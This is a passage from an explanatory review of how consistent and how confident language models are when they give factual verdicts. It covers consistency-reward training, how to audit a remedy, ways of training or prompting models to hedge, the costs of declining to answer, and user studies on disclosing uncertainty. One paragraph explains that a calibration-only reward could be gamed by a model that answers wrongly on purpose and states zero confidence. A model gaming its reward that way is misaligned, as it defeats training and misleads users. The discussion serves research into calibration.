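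*From the Inside Out* (2026) describes the same pattern in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, where the share of answers that matched the majority quickly reached its ceiling without a comparable gain in accuracy. Encouraging the model to try other answers doesn't solve the problem by itself. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that if the encouragement treats all answers alike, it can keep the right answer from disappearing but can't make it more common than a wrong majority answer.

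Training on wrong majorities is not always harmful. He and colleagues trained their model separately on six problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and two unrelated problems went from wrong to right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests that majority votes can sometimes replace correct answers in training because the errors across a batch of questions may largely cancel out if they don't push the model in a common direction. This is a reason for caution with factual verdicts, since a tendency to answer "true" can produce the same error on many claims.

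The results are better when training also rewards correct answers. The study of Wikipedia search trained its models with Con-RAG, which rewards each answer for resembling the answers to other paraphrases of the same question. The researchers compared three versions on trivia questions, using the small model Qwen2.5-3B.

| What the training rewarded | Exactly right answers | Consistency across paraphrases |
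|---|---|---|
| Consistency only | 51.5% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 81.8% |

Rewarding both consistency and accuracy gave the best result on each, so improving one doesn't have to reduce the other. On open-ended questions, where the researchers rewarded only consistency, the effect on accuracy was small and mixed. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B's consistency rose from 63% to 73% and its accuracy, as judged by another model, rose from 74% to 78%. On another, consistency rose from 53% to 59% but accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. A penalty for moving too far from the original model probably helped prevent the collapse that He and colleagues saw.

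A model trained with the combined reward can still be consistently wrong. On the hardest set of multi-step questions, Con-RAG raised the share of exactly right answers from 8% to 23%. Consistency reached 93% when every paraphrase came with the same passages. A user who rephrased a question would usually have got the same answer, but most of those answers didn't match the correct one. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* reports accuracy alongside consistency because a system can consistently repeat a wrong or generic answer.

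### When to accept a remedy

Agreement alone can't show whether a remedy worked. In two invented audits of 100 claims each, the model is always right on 60 claims, always wrong on 10 and inconsistent on 30. In audit A, it has a 60% chance of being right on 20 of the inconsistent claims and a 40% chance on the other 10. In audit B, it has a 60% chance on 10 and a 40% chance on 20. The remedy makes the model give its majority verdict every time.

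| | Accuracy | Pairwise agreement | Claims wrong on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit A, before | 76% | 86% | 10% |
| Audit A, after | 80% | 100% | 20% |
| Audit B, before | 74% | 86% | 10% |
| Audit B, after | 70% | 100% | 30% |

Agreement improves by the same amount in both audits, but accuracy rises in audit A and falls in the other. Stable errors, which are claims the model gets wrong every time, increase in both. In audit A they double, even though the model is right more often overall.

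A reasonable way to test a remedy is to rerun the audit on new claims and report accuracy, agreement and stable errors together. The claims have to be new because a remedy chosen for its results on one set of claims will usually look better on that set than on others. The remedy passes if agreement rises, accuracy doesn't fall, and stable errors stay below a limit the auditor set beforehand. The limit should be strict for drug interactions but can be looser for trivia.

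Both versions of the system should judge the same new claims, with the same number of runs. If the remedy is a vote of nine, each run of the new system is one complete vote, so ten runs per claim take 90 queries. The auditor should also measure agreement across wordings. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested models that compare two answers. On one benchmark, Qwen 3 8B and Claude Opus 4.6 were almost equally consistent when asked the same question repeatedly, with alphas of 0.98 and 0.97, but swapping the order of the answers changed Qwen's verdict on 37% of items and Claude's on 2%.

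Confirming a small gain in accuracy takes many claims. Suppose a remedy changes the majority verdict on 30 of 200 claims, correcting 20 and making 10 wrong. Accuracy rises by 5 percentage points, but a remedy with no real effect would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. The auditor should also check true and false claims separately, since a remedy that strengthens a tendency to say "true" will correct some verdicts on true claims and make some on false claims wrong.

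## Telling users how unsettled a verdict is

No remedy removes all the variation between runs, so developers of products that give verdicts have to decide what to tell users about the rest. They have four main options.

| What the user sees | How the system produces it | Extra queries | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True (70% confident)" | The model writes a number with its verdict | None | The number may be too high, and readers disagree about what it measures |
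| "This is probably true" | The model adds a hedge as it writes | None | The hedge may be unrelated to how often the model would repeat the verdict |
| "7 of 10 runs returned 'true'" | The system repeats the question and counts verdicts | Nine | A stable error looks like certainty |
| No verdict | The system withholds verdicts whose confidence is below a threshold | None with a stated probability, nine with a count | Users lose many right verdicts and may take silence as a sign that the claim is false |

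A stated probability is the easiest signal to add, and for strong models it can provide much of the available information about how unsettled a verdict is. But according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), telling a model to give accurate probabilities doesn't reliably fix overconfidence, and the numbers change with the wording of the request. Combining stated probabilities with repeated runs can help, but it requires extra queries.

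### Instructions that make models hedge

Hedges in words are also free, but models rarely use them well without help. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the uncertainty 16 models expressed matched their confidence, using 1,000 questions from each of ten sets. It estimated confidence by sampling 20 further answers per question. With no instruction to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 on the cMFG scale, where a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Simply asking them to do so raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even with the best wording for each model and question set.

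MetaFaith is a way to write better instructions for the model that answers the questions. It uses a master prompt to have GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet write them. The most successful instructions described the answering model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and included examples of hedging phrases. A developer only has to paste the instructions into the system prompt, so the method also works on models whose weights are secret.

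On 14 models, all now obsolete, MetaFaith raised the average score by up to 0.30 over no instruction and up to 0.24 over a simple request. The largest relative gain was 61%. On PopQA, a set of hard trivia questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with a simple request and 0.75 with MetaFaith, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.53 and about 0.73. Human judges preferred replies produced with MetaFaith to those produced with the simple request 83% of the time.

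GPT-4o-mini still reached about 0.69 when Liu and colleagues removed the language about self-awareness, which they consider crucial, and kept the hedging examples. Across the four models in this test, the shortened instructions produced roughly half to three-quarters of the gain. The scores also don't prove that the models hedged on the right answers, since hedging fifty-fifty every time would also score 0.75.

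Methods that match confidence to accuracy can make wording less faithful. When the researchers added one such method to the simple request, GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.21. With another method, it fell to 0.13.

If a model uses "probably" differently from people but always in the same way, a developer could translate it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it, then used the average to predict its confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on average for new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 for questions from a different one, so a translation based on history questions might fail on medical ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors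 were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its average confidence barely differed from one hedge to another.

### Training models to hedge

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used disagreements among a model's answers to train it to hedge. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions and calculated how often the other answers contradicted each one. They added a hedge to match each answer's confidence, such as "likely" for 0.6, and trained the model on the results. The work took less than a day on one graphics chip, and the trained model needs only one query per answer.

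Three small open models rose from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79. The largest of the three lost about 0.5 to 3.6 points of accuracy, depending on the questions and the wording of the hedges.

These hedges describe how often a model repeats an answer, so they can be misleading as statements about the world. On PopQA, the largest model labelled 54% of its answers "impossible" or "almost impossible". A reader told it is "almost impossible" that a certain person directed a film will take this as a confident denial, but the label means only that the model would rarely give that name again.

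The same training would make more sense on true-or-false claims. At a verdict rate of 0.6, it would turn a "true" reply into "it is likely that this is true" and a "false" reply into "it is somewhat doubtful that this is false", so the two users would get much the same message.

Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that predicts a numerical confidence from the network's internal representation of the question and answer. It scored 0.81 on PopQA, compared with 0.78 for the same model's verbal hedges, so a single pass through a trained network can replace repeated runs. Other researchers have adjusted a network's internal signals to make its wording more or less certain. This method requires access to the weights and is hard to extend to new situations because it relies on probes fixed in advance.

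### Rewards for accurate confidence

Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs. If only right answers earn a reward, a guess has some chance of earning one and an admission of ignorance has none, so the model learns to guess. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a remedy that also scores the model's stated confidence. One such reward, from *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is

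reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is a penalty called the Brier score. If a model is right 60% of the time and always states 0.6, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If it always states 1, the penalty rises to 0.40. No other number does better than the true one, which is why statisticians call the score "proper". *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses proper scores to train models that reason before answering, and *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the Brier score for ordinary fine-tuning.

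Rewarding calibration alone can encourage wrong answers. A model that answers wrongly on purpose and states a confidence of 0 gets no penalty, while an honest model that is right 60% of the time gets an average penalty of 0.24. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns about this and proves that certain combined rewards avoid it. In the formula above, the first c prevents this. With an honest confidence, the average reward is the square of the model's accuracy, so being right more often always raises it.

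These rewards train a model to match its confidence to the truth, whereas faithful uncertainty means matching it to the model's own consistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) rewards both. Its models state a confidence for each sentence and get a higher reward when that number matches how often they would repeat the sentence. The models also predict how well their numbers will match, and the training gives extra weight to good replies with accurate predictions. A separate model then turns the numbers into hedges, so a company can change the style without retraining.

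The table compares the methods on ten sets of questions, using a revised version of the cMFG score.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith instructions | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without the self-prediction | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
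| Full method, with hedges in words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

Fine-tuning on hedged answers cut Qwen's accuracy by 17 points, far more than Eikema and colleagues found with their models. The full method raised faithfulness the most and did not reduce accuracy. On PopQA it also worked about equally well at every level of confidence, which a model that always used the same hedge could not do. The small trained models scored higher than GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), which are much larger but had only MetaFaith instructions. Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, so it is not yet known whether the method works as well on the largest ones.

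### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches average accuracy, while discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

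Suppose three models are each right on 75 of 100 claims.

| Model | Stated confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% on every claim | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | 95% on 60 claims (57 right) and 45% on 40 claims (18 right) | Yes | 0.82 |
| C | 99% on every right answer and 90% on every wrong one | No | 1.00 |

Calibration matters when a user takes the stated confidence literally. Model C would badly mislead such a user, because its "90%" answers are all wrong. Discrimination matters when a system decides which answers to withhold. Withholding everything below 95% would remove all of model C's errors and none of its right answers. For model B, the same rule would reduce the errors from 25 to 3 but also withhold 18 of the 75 right answers. No threshold helps with model A, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

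### What declining to answer costs

A system that outputs probabilities can decline to give a verdict when the probability is below a threshold. The threshold should depend on the stakes. If a wrong verdict does four times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worthwhile on average only when the model is more than 80% likely to be right.

In a 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues simulated how many right answers a model must discard to reduce its errors. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, 25% of them wrong, and gave them confidence scores that were almost perfectly calibrated but overlapped heavily between right and wrong answers (AUROC 0.71). To cut errors from 25% to 5%, the simulated model had to discard 52% of its right answers.

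The 5% is a share of all the questions, including those the model declined. The model answered about 41% of the questions, and about 12% of these answers were wrong. To reduce errors to 5% of the answers given, the model would have to discard far more of its right answers, about 97% with the distributions that Yona and colleagues used.

Fewer right answers are lost when right and wrong answers are better distinguished. In published tests on realistic factual questions, AUROC, which measures this ability, mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. At 0.85, the same reduction in errors would discard about 28% of right answers, and the loss falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95. Many of these results come from older models such as GPT-4, so a company should measure AUROC on its own system.

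Hedges that a model adds unprompted are a poor guide to which answers to withhold. In the trivia tests by Sadi and colleagues, dropping every hedged answer would have lowered the error rate only from about 44% to 40%.

Yona and colleagues prefer hedging to declining because it preserves the right answers. If a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of a group of answers, about 60% of them are right, and declining would withhold those too. Hedging still gives users the answers, but the benefit depends on whether they notice the hedge and act on it.

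### A policy based on ten runs

A company that runs each claim ten times could state the verdict without hedging if all ten runs agree, hedge if seven to nine agree, and call the matter unsettled if "true" appears four to six times. The table shows how likely a true claim is to get each message, assuming the runs are independent.

| Verdict rate | Flat "true" | Hedged "true" | Unsettled | Hedged "false" | Flat "false" |
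|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 63.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 37.6% | 56.3% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 17.1% | 65.6% | 17.1% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The policy works well on a claim with a verdict rate of 0.6, such as the Danube example. With single runs and unhedged wording, two users would get opposite verdicts 48% of the time. Under the policy, one would be told "true" and the other "false", with or without a hedge, only about 4% of the time. But they would still get different messages 54% of the time, because chance affects what each user sees. The company could save the first result and show it to everyone, which would end the disagreement but also make a chance result permanent.

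At a verdict rate of 0.9, about a third of users would get no warning that the model sometimes gives the opposite verdict.

The last row shows the policy's main weakness. If a model is wrong ten times out of ten, every user gets a false verdict with no hedge, at ten times the usual cost. On the business hypotheses that Cicek and colleagues tested, the policy would have left 86.8% of GPT-5 mini's verdicts unhedged, and 16% of those would have been wrong. Around 70% of the model's errors would have carried no warning. The hedges would have had some value, since the error rate among hedged verdicts would have been higher, at least 30%.

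Before launch, a company can test the policy on claims with known answers and count how often each message is right. If flat verdicts are right only 84% of the time, the company should soften them or require a reliable source before giving one. Using several wordings across the ten runs would also reveal verdicts that are stable only under one phrasing.

Running every question ten times may be too expensive. It is cheaper to let the model hedge in a single run and use repeated runs as an occasional check. Liu and Cohan also treat hedges as nearly free in daily use and repeated sampling as an offline test.

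### How readers interpret hedges

Eikema and colleagues took their hedges from a meta-analysis of how people translate words of probability into numbers. They use "possible" for 40% to 55%, "likely" for 55% to 70%, "quite likely" for 70% to 80% and "very likely" for 80% to 90%. If readers treat "probably" like "likely", it suits a verdict that seven of ten runs support but is too weak for one that nine support. Individual readers also differ widely, so a company can't assume that any phrase means the same number to everyone.

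Letting a model choose the words for a probability makes the problem worse. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank probability words in much the same order as people do but assign them higher numbers. A company that has a model express a probability such as 60% in words should therefore give it a fixed list of phrases.

Numbers are more precise but just as ambiguous. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the number as the chance that the reply was right, some as the share of the reply that was accurate, and some as the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. A label such as "8 of 10 runs gave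 this verdict" leaves less room for these misreadings, but the researchers did not test that format.

### Whether disclosure changes what users do

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. Of these, 79% considered it important to know when a model is unsure about health questions, and 59% about everyday ones. Yet asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common ways to check an answer.

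In one experiment, hedging an answer in words had a large effect on whether people relied on it. Participants in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) saw answers from an imaginary system and chose whether to rely on each one or look it up. They looked up about 90% of hedged answers and relied on nearly 90% of unhedged ones, such as "The answer is (A)". Readers therefore take an unhedged answer to be certain, which makes unhedged verdicts especially harmful when they are wrong. When the system had been overconfident in earlier rounds, participants started to rely on some hedged answers too, and they kept making worse decisions even after several rounds in which its wording was accurate.

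The effects were much weaker in more realistic settings. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot reply about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Most replies came with a confidence label, a percentage or information about sources. These additions slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people found the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the reply was right. Users of a fact-checker rarely learn whether its verdict is right, so the small initial effect is the relevant one for them. People were skeptical of medical replies whatever the label.

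Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured behavior directly in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could follow links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it in one of three formats.

| Format | Agreed with the model | Final answer right |
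|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step of the argument | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Only the increase in agreement with highlighted words was statistically significant, and no format made people more accurate. Scores for each step led people to open fewer links and make fewer searches, perhaps because the checking already seemed done. The scores were part of the problem, since GPT-4o-mini, like many models, often had high confidence scores when it was wrong.

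A useful disclosure leads people to check the wrong answers, because checking right ones wastes time. The single score may have done this to some extent. People who saw it reported searching the web for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, while the group without scores showed no significant difference between the two. But the extra searches did not lead to more right answers, and people who saw the score were less confident in their own conclusions.
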